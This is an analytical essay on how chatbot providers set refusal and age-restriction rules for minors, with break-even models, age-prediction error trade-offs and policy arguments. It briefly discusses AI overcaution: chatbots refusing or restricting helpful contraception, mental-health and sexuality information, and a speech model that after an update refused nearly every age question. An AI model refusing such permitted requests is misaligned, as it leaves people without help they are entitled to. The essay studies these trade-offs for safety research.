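Take a chatbot that refuses some requests but stays open to minors. In Kireyev's study of conversation logs, the largest measured effect of a refusal was a drop of 17.4 percentage points in the share of users who wrote again. That figure counts people who left a conversation, not people who switched. But suppose that 17.4% of refused users all took their question to another chatbot. With the earlier invented values, a harm of 3 under the lenient rule and 1 under the strict one, the harm on the alternative (A) at which the strict rule breaks even is:

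0.174 × (A − 1) = 3 − 1, so A ≈ 12.5

The strict rule raises total harm only if a conversation on the alternative is more than four times as harmful as it was under the lenient rule.

Now suppose that the provider shuts minors out, and that they respond as adults did when pornography sites closed. About 59% evade the ban and face the same harm as before, 21% switch and 21% stop, with a harm of 0. The break-even point is much lower:

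0.59 × 3 + 0.21 × A = 3, so A ≈ 5.9

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. If equal numbers of users switch and stop, the answer is 6. If the alternative has a harm of 8, as in the earlier examples, the refusals lower total harm per 100 conversations from 300 to about 222, while the exclusion raises it to about 342.

The results differ because a refusal benefits more users for each one who switches. For every user who switches after a refusal, nearly five stay and get a safer reply, which saves 2 units of harm each. After an exclusion, nobody gets a safer reply, so the only benefit comes from users who stop, and there is just one of them for each user who switches. Evaders don't affect whether an exclusion does good or harm, but a large number of them makes either effect smaller.

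Both results depend on generous assumptions. The refusal example assumes that everyone who stays accepts the refusal. If half of them get the dangerous answer by rewording the request, the break-even harm falls from 12.5 to about 7.7. If everyone who stays accepts the refusal but the users who switch face three times the average risk, the break-even harm falls to about 4.8. The exclusion example assumes that stopping does a teenager no harm. If losing the chatbot does a harm of 1, the result falls from 5.9 to about 4.9.

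The benefit of the refusal matters even more. Suppose the provider refuses a fairly harmless question, and harm falls only from 1.2 to 1. If 17.4% switch to an alternative, the rule backfires once that alternative's harm exceeds about 2.1. The same rate of switching can be acceptable for one kind of request and far too high for another, so a provider shouldn't choose a single level of strictness for all requests.

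### Deciding request by request

A provider could work through each type of request in five steps:

1. Estimate how much harm a full answer would do, including to the few teenagers already at risk. If a refusal would do more harm than the answer, answer.
2. Look for a partial answer, and ask how much of what the teenager wanted it leaves out.
3. Find out how easily she could get the same thing elsewhere, and whether she would be in more danger there than if this chatbot had simply answered.
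4. Repeat the exercise for different ages, since a reply that suits a 17-year-old may not suit a 13-year-old.
5. Calculate the break-even share before the rule takes effect, and write down what evidence would lead to a change.

The table applies this to three requests, again with invented values.

| Request | Harm if answered | Harm if restricted | Harm on the alternative | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
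| Advice on contraception | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | None: a refusal does harm even if nobody leaves |
| Romantic role-play | 3 | 1 | 8 | 29% |
| Self-harm methods | 30 | 5 | 32 | 93% |

**Contraception.** A 15-year-old asks which contraceptives work best and whether she can get them without telling her mother. Accurate information carries little risk, while a refusal could contribute to an unplanned pregnancy. She can easily find good health websites, but also rumors on forums. Only telling her to see a doctor would leave out nearly everything she asked for, so the chatbot should answer in full and explain that confidentiality rules depend on where she lives. It should give a 13-year-old the same facts, but also gently ask whether anyone is pressuring her and how old her partner is.

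A cautious company could easily restrict too much. Ambrose warns that vague legal duties to prevent harm may lead services to make helpful material on sexuality, mental health and eating disorders harder for minors to find. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* gives examples of what the teen version may reduce, including gore, risky viral challenges, role-play and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, but it doesn't list sexual health information.

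A 16-year-old asks a chatbot to role-play as her boyfriend. A single conversation may do little damage, but having one every night for months could do a lot. Companion apps offer this role-play and handle emergencies much worse than general chatbots do, so refusing it can backfire at a much lower rate of switching than refusing to give self-harm methods.

According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, OpenAI's principles for under-18s rule out romantic language and first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if the role-play isn't graphic or explicit. The chatbot could still help a teenager write a love story about two characters, or practice asking somebody out. Writing a story may be almost as good as role-play for a teenager who likes writing fiction, but it won't satisfy one who is lonely and wants a partner, so the chatbot should also ask about the loneliness. A provider can reasonably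 allow more romance in a story for a 16-year-old than for a 13-year-old, but it should never allow sexual role-play with anyone under 18.

**Self-harm methods.** A full answer could kill the teenager who asks. If another chatbot supplies the method instead, the harm is about the same, or slightly greater if that chatbot offers no crisis support. Nearly everyone would therefore have to switch before a refusal raised total harm, so the formula supports the firmest refusals where the answer is most dangerous.

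An adult in crisis shouldn't get a method of self-harm any more than a teenager should. The provider can therefore refuse such requests from everyone, and a false birthdate makes no difference. It can still do a lot about the harm that remains after a refusal. The reply should ask whether the user is safe now, keep them talking and help them reach a person. The Youth AI Safety Institute sets a 95% threshold for its tests of the most severe harms, and ChatGPT for Teens fell short on three of the five.

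### Two ways to get an age wrong

Rules that depend on age are only as good as the provider's estimate of it. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026, according to its announcement *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The system bases its estimate on the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed. The estimate can change, so an account may start in the adult version and later move to the teen one. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version can get the adult version back by giving a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company.

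Suppose the system estimates the probability that each account's owner is under 18. If the provider lowers the threshold for the teen version from 50% to 20%, it misses fewer minors but wrongly restricts more adults. Only better evidence about users can reduce both errors.

Catching a few more minors can mean wrongly flagging many more adults. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that guesses from a conversation whether the user is a minor. The test used 1,665 synthetic Chinese dialogues in which nobody stated an age, half of them with minors. The full system found 90.4% of the minors, and 93.6% of the users it flagged were minors. A version without background information, such as the timing of the conversations and similar earlier cases, found 92.3% of the minors, but only 86.7% of its flags were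 correct. It caught about 15 more minors and wrongly flagged about 66 more adults. The study changed the system's information rather than its threshold, but a provider that lowers its threshold faces the same kind of trade-off.

Most chatbot users are adults, which makes the trade-off worse. The table applies the two versions' error rates to 1,000 users, 100 of them minors.

| Version | Minors found | Minors missed | Adults wrongly restricted |
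|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90 | 10 | 56 |
| Without background information | 92 | 8 | 127 |

The second version restricts 71 more adults to protect two more minors. Human reviewers wouldn't necessarily do better. When 50 adults read 40 of the dialogues, chosen to include many difficult ones, they judged 72.6% correctly overall but only 54.8% of the borderline cases, little better than guessing.

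Published accuracy figures often cover only one of the two errors. Ambrose cites a rate of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds from Yoti, a company that estimates ages from faces, but a system that called everybody a minor would score 100% on that measure. The US standards agency NIST tests how often each algorithm judges people below a given age to be older and how often it judges people above that age to be younger. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the best algorithm in NIST's "Challenge 25" test had a false positive rate of 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. If the legal limit is 18, requiring people to look 25 leaves a wide margin for error, but many 18- to 24-year-olds then have to prove their age in another way.

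Younger children are a particular problem because they tend to talk to AI rather than type. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, played recordings of children under 13 to three speech-processing AI models. The models mistook the children for over-13s in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses, and each model that gave an age mistook at least a few children aged 5 to 11 for adults. During the research, a newer version replaced one of the models and refused nearly every question about age. A provider therefore can't assume that its age checks will still work after the next update.

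OpenAI's system missed about 12% of minors, according to The Decoder, which cites the Wall Street Journal. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, roughly 100 million of them under 18, so that error rate would put 12 million minors in the adult version. If the system also misjudged 5% of adults, a rate chosen only for illustration, the teen version would have 45 million adults and 88 million minors. The miss rate may be higher for teenagers who register as adults, since the Youth AI Safety Institute's adult-registered test accounts never moved to the teen version.

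OpenAI has accepted that it will mistake some adults for minors in order to protect minors, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT will guess if you're a teen* reported in 2025. Many of these adults dislike being misjudged and having to hand over more personal details, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*. OpenAI also earns less from them, because it shows no advertisements on accounts that it believes belong to minors. The adults' annoyance and the lost revenue both give OpenAI a commercial reason to raise the threshold for treating a user as a minor, and so to miss more minors.

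A provider could set the threshold by weighing the two errors. Let *b* be the benefit of protecting a minor and *c* the cost of restricting an adult. The provider should treat an account as a minor's if the probability that it belongs to one is greater than

c / (b + c)

If protecting a minor does nine times as much good as restricting an adult does harm, the threshold for moving an account to the teen version is a 10% chance that the user is a minor. If half of that benefit disappears because some minors leave for riskier services, the ratio falls to 4.5 and the threshold rises to about 18%. Displacement is therefore a reason to be somewhat more cautious about moving accounts to the teen version, as well as about how strict to make it.

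The threshold can vary by restriction. Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era*, written for Common Sense Media, that the consequences of a wrong age depend on what the age check is for. An adult who gets extra privacy by mistake loses little, but one who can't buy or read something has a real complaint. A provider could turn on break reminders even when the probability that the user is a minor is low, and require proof of adulthood before offering sexual content. Zhang and colleagues add that an age estimate alone shouldn't trigger a high-stakes action, and that users in doubtful cases need a way to appeal.

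### What a provider could measure

No single measure captures evasion, switching and stopping, so a provider needs several.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests after a refusal | Attempts to evade the rule by rewording | A few very persistent users can dominate the figures |
| Return rates after a week and a month | Whether refused users stay away longer than similar users who got an answer | Switching and stopping look the same, and a teenager may return only for homework |
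| New birthdates and failed age checks | Attempts to pass as an adult | Successful attempts don't appear |
| Exit surveys | Where users went, why, and whether they lost help they needed | Those with something to hide are the least likely to answer |
| Outside panels that record app use | Switching between companies | They miss borrowed phones and models on home computers |
| Staged rollouts | Which changes the new rule caused | Without outside data, they can't show where users went |

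The cheapest first step is for the provider to analyze its own logs. Kireyev's method costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, and Kireyev suggests repeating the analysis regularly, for example every quarter, because users and their requests change. But the method measures only whether a user writes again in the same conversation. Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot in which a single failed exchange preceded about 45% of long-term departures, and three or fewer preceded 90%. Failed banking requests differ from safety refusals, but the study suggests that a few bad experiences can be enough to drive users away, and that a provider should track return rates for weeks.

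ChatGPT doesn't let users edit their date of birth, so OpenAI would have to look for teenagers who open a second account as an adult, and count those who try to verify an adult age with Persona and fail. Both counts would miss some teenagers, but a sudden rise after a new restriction would still be a useful warning, especially if the restriction covered something harmless, such as homework.

A staged rollout gives stronger evidence about cause, as the staggered start of the age-check laws did for Brown and colleagues. OpenAI introduced the ChatGPT for Teens features to teen accounts gradually, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute, so it could have compared the teenagers who got them first with those still waiting. To detect a rise from 10% to 11% in the share of teenagers who don't come back, a company would need about 15,000 in each group. ChatGPT could easily reach that number, but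 a typical survey of 1,000 teenagers is far too small.

The provider should decide in advance which results would lead it to change the rule. The break-even share for romantic role-play is 29%, so an outside panel's estimate of 5% to 12% switching would support keeping the rule. An estimate of 35% to 50% would be a reason to offer a better partial answer or relax the rule. If the range included 29%, the provider would need more data, particularly on whether the teenagers who left were those most at risk. Publishing these limits before seeing the results would make it harder for the provider to explain away an unwelcome one.

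### Which trials would be wrong

To test refusals directly, a company would have to deliberately answer risky requests that it would otherwise refuse, as Kireyev notes. With minors, that rules out the most obvious experiments:

- giving a random group self-harm methods, fasting plans or sexual role-play
- taking crisis support or a working safety alert away from a comparison group
- steering teenagers toward a riskier chatbot to see what happens to them
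- telling them that a conversation is private when a parent may receive an alert

Parental consent wouldn't make these trials acceptable, because each exposes a child to a serious risk that the researchers could avoid.

A provider can still compare replies that child psychologists consider equally safe. It could randomly give teenagers like the swimmer one of two explanations for leaving out a fasting plan, then compare how often each group asks again, returns the next day or accepts help preparing for a race. It could also randomize the order in which regions get a new rule, provided nobody yet has good reason to think either the old or the new rule is safer. An independent ethics board should approve such a trial and be able to stop it. For the most dangerous requests, researchers can use simulated teenagers to compare chatbots' answers, though a simulation can't show where real teenagers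 would go instead.

### What one company cannot fix

A company can make its own chatbot safer, but it can't make a companion app follow the same rules or stop a teenager from telling each service a different age. An age signal from the device would help with the second problem. Fazlullah and colleagues describe California's AB 1043, passed in 2025 with support from Google and Meta, which requires operating systems and app stores to tell apps the age a parent has declared for a child. Ambrose prefers a voluntary "child flag" that parents switch on when they set up a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag, but they wouldn't need to collect more personal information.

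Both approaches rely on parents. A hand-me-down phone may still identify its user as a 45-year-old, and the least attentive parents may never switch on a voluntary flag. Their children are probably among those who most need protection.

Device signals mainly prevent evasion, which makes a ban's effects larger, whether good or bad. Suppose nobody can evade the ban, half of the users switch to an alternative, and the other half stop. If the alternative has a harm of 4 per conversation, total harm per 100 conversations falls from 300 to 200, compared with about 259 when 59% evade. But if the alternative has a harm of 8, total harm rises to 400 instead of 342. Better age checks are therefore much more valuable if the services teenagers can switch to also have to follow basic rules.

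The services most likely to ignore such rules are small or foreign. France's media regulator can block websites that don't comply with its age rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025). The research on piracy suggests that blocking many sites works better than blocking one, but regulators can't block a model that already runs on a home computer.

Strict rules can also hurt careful small companies. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* argues that OpenAI can survive an occasional lawsuit, while a small team that releases an open-weight model may be unable to take the legal risk. If such teams give up, teenagers may be left with a few large companies and the services that ignore the law. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring a few inexpensive protections from every provider, such as respecting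 the age signal, refusing sexual role-play with minors and referring users in crisis to help. They could require detailed risk assessments only from services with many young users.

### "They will only go elsewhere"

People who oppose a restriction often say that teenagers will go elsewhere. Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics make this argument most directly in the Tech Policy Press article. They warn that age rules for chatbots could push children toward foreign providers or models that children run themselves, which have the least protection. Even a separate teen version could have this effect if teenagers think it is worse than the adult one.

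Two other organizations are less clearly on their side than they first appear. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, worries that bans would cut teenagers off from useful tools and strengthen the largest companies, but it doesn't claim that teenagers would switch, and it calls a restricted version for minors a sensible compromise. Ambrose, who works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, says that children often get around bans and could avoid time limits by opening several accounts or borrowing a parent's, but this is evading restrictions rather than switching to another product.

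Some evidence supports the claim about switching, but most of it concerns adults and pornography. The NYU center's own *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* studied internet searches, which can't show how old the users were or how much danger they ended up in. The argument also needs numbers, because some teenagers will almost certainly go elsewhere under any restriction, and the restriction can still protect the rest.

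Fazlullah and colleagues reply that people under 21 have always got into bars with fake IDs, and bouncers still check at the door. Baroness Kidron, the British peer who campaigned for the UK's design code for services that children use, has long argued that companies should build these services with children in mind. The comparison with bars is persuasive about teenagers who evade checks but weaker about those who switch services. A teenager turned away from one bar usually finds a bouncer at the next, but one turned away from a chatbot may find another that lets them in.

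The "elsewhere" argument is strongest against bans by a single company, such as the one Common Sense Media has proposed. After testing ChatGPT for Teens, its Youth AI Safety Institute called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer a safe version, and Fowler argues that ChatGPT should be 18+ until then. If teenagers responded like adult-site users, a ban would raise total harm once the alternatives were about twice as harmful as ChatGPT. In the *SAFE-Teen* test, several competitors' models without a teen prompt failed at least three times as often as one of OpenAI's models with one, so a ban by OpenAI alone could well do damage. The proposal makes more sense as a short pause to press OpenAI to fix its product, or as a standard for every major chatbot.

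The argument for relaxing safeguards becomes dangerous if every company uses it. Suppose a strict chatbot has a harm of 1 per conversation and loses 17.4% of the users it refuses, but could keep them all by relaxing its rule to a harm of 2. Relaxing would bring total harm to 200 per 100 conversations. If the users who leave go to a companion app with a harm of 8, total harm under the strict rule is 222, so relaxing helps. If they go to an equally strict competitor, total harm under the strict rule is only 100, so relaxing doubles it. Relaxing reduces total harm only if more than about 82% of those who leave choose the companion app and the rest choose the strict competitor.

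The company can't tell from its own records which of these is happening, but it has a commercial reason to assume that its competitors are less safe. If the major chatbot companies all relax their rules, each can cite the others as a reason to relax them further. A company that says its users will leave for less safe services should therefore have to provide evidence of where they go.

Some limits should hold even if a provider could show that they push young users toward less safe apps. A provider whose AI engages in sexual role-play with a 13-year-old is itself harming that child, even if a worse app exists. *Digital Companions, Real Consequences* (2025), an opinion piece from the Canadian technology law clinic CIPPIC, compares the duty to protect minors with car safety, in which governments require seat belts, manufacturers install them, and parents and teachers show children how to use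 them. A carmaker must still install seat belts even if some customers would then buy an older car without any.

Firm limits can also help protect teenagers who switch chatbots. If every major chatbot refuses to give self-harm methods, a teenager who tries a second and a third gets the same refusal, and perhaps another chance to talk to someone. This only works if companies keep the limit when users threaten to leave. Providers should set few such limits, though, because one that refuses all sensitive topics will also turn away a 15-year-old who asks about contraception.
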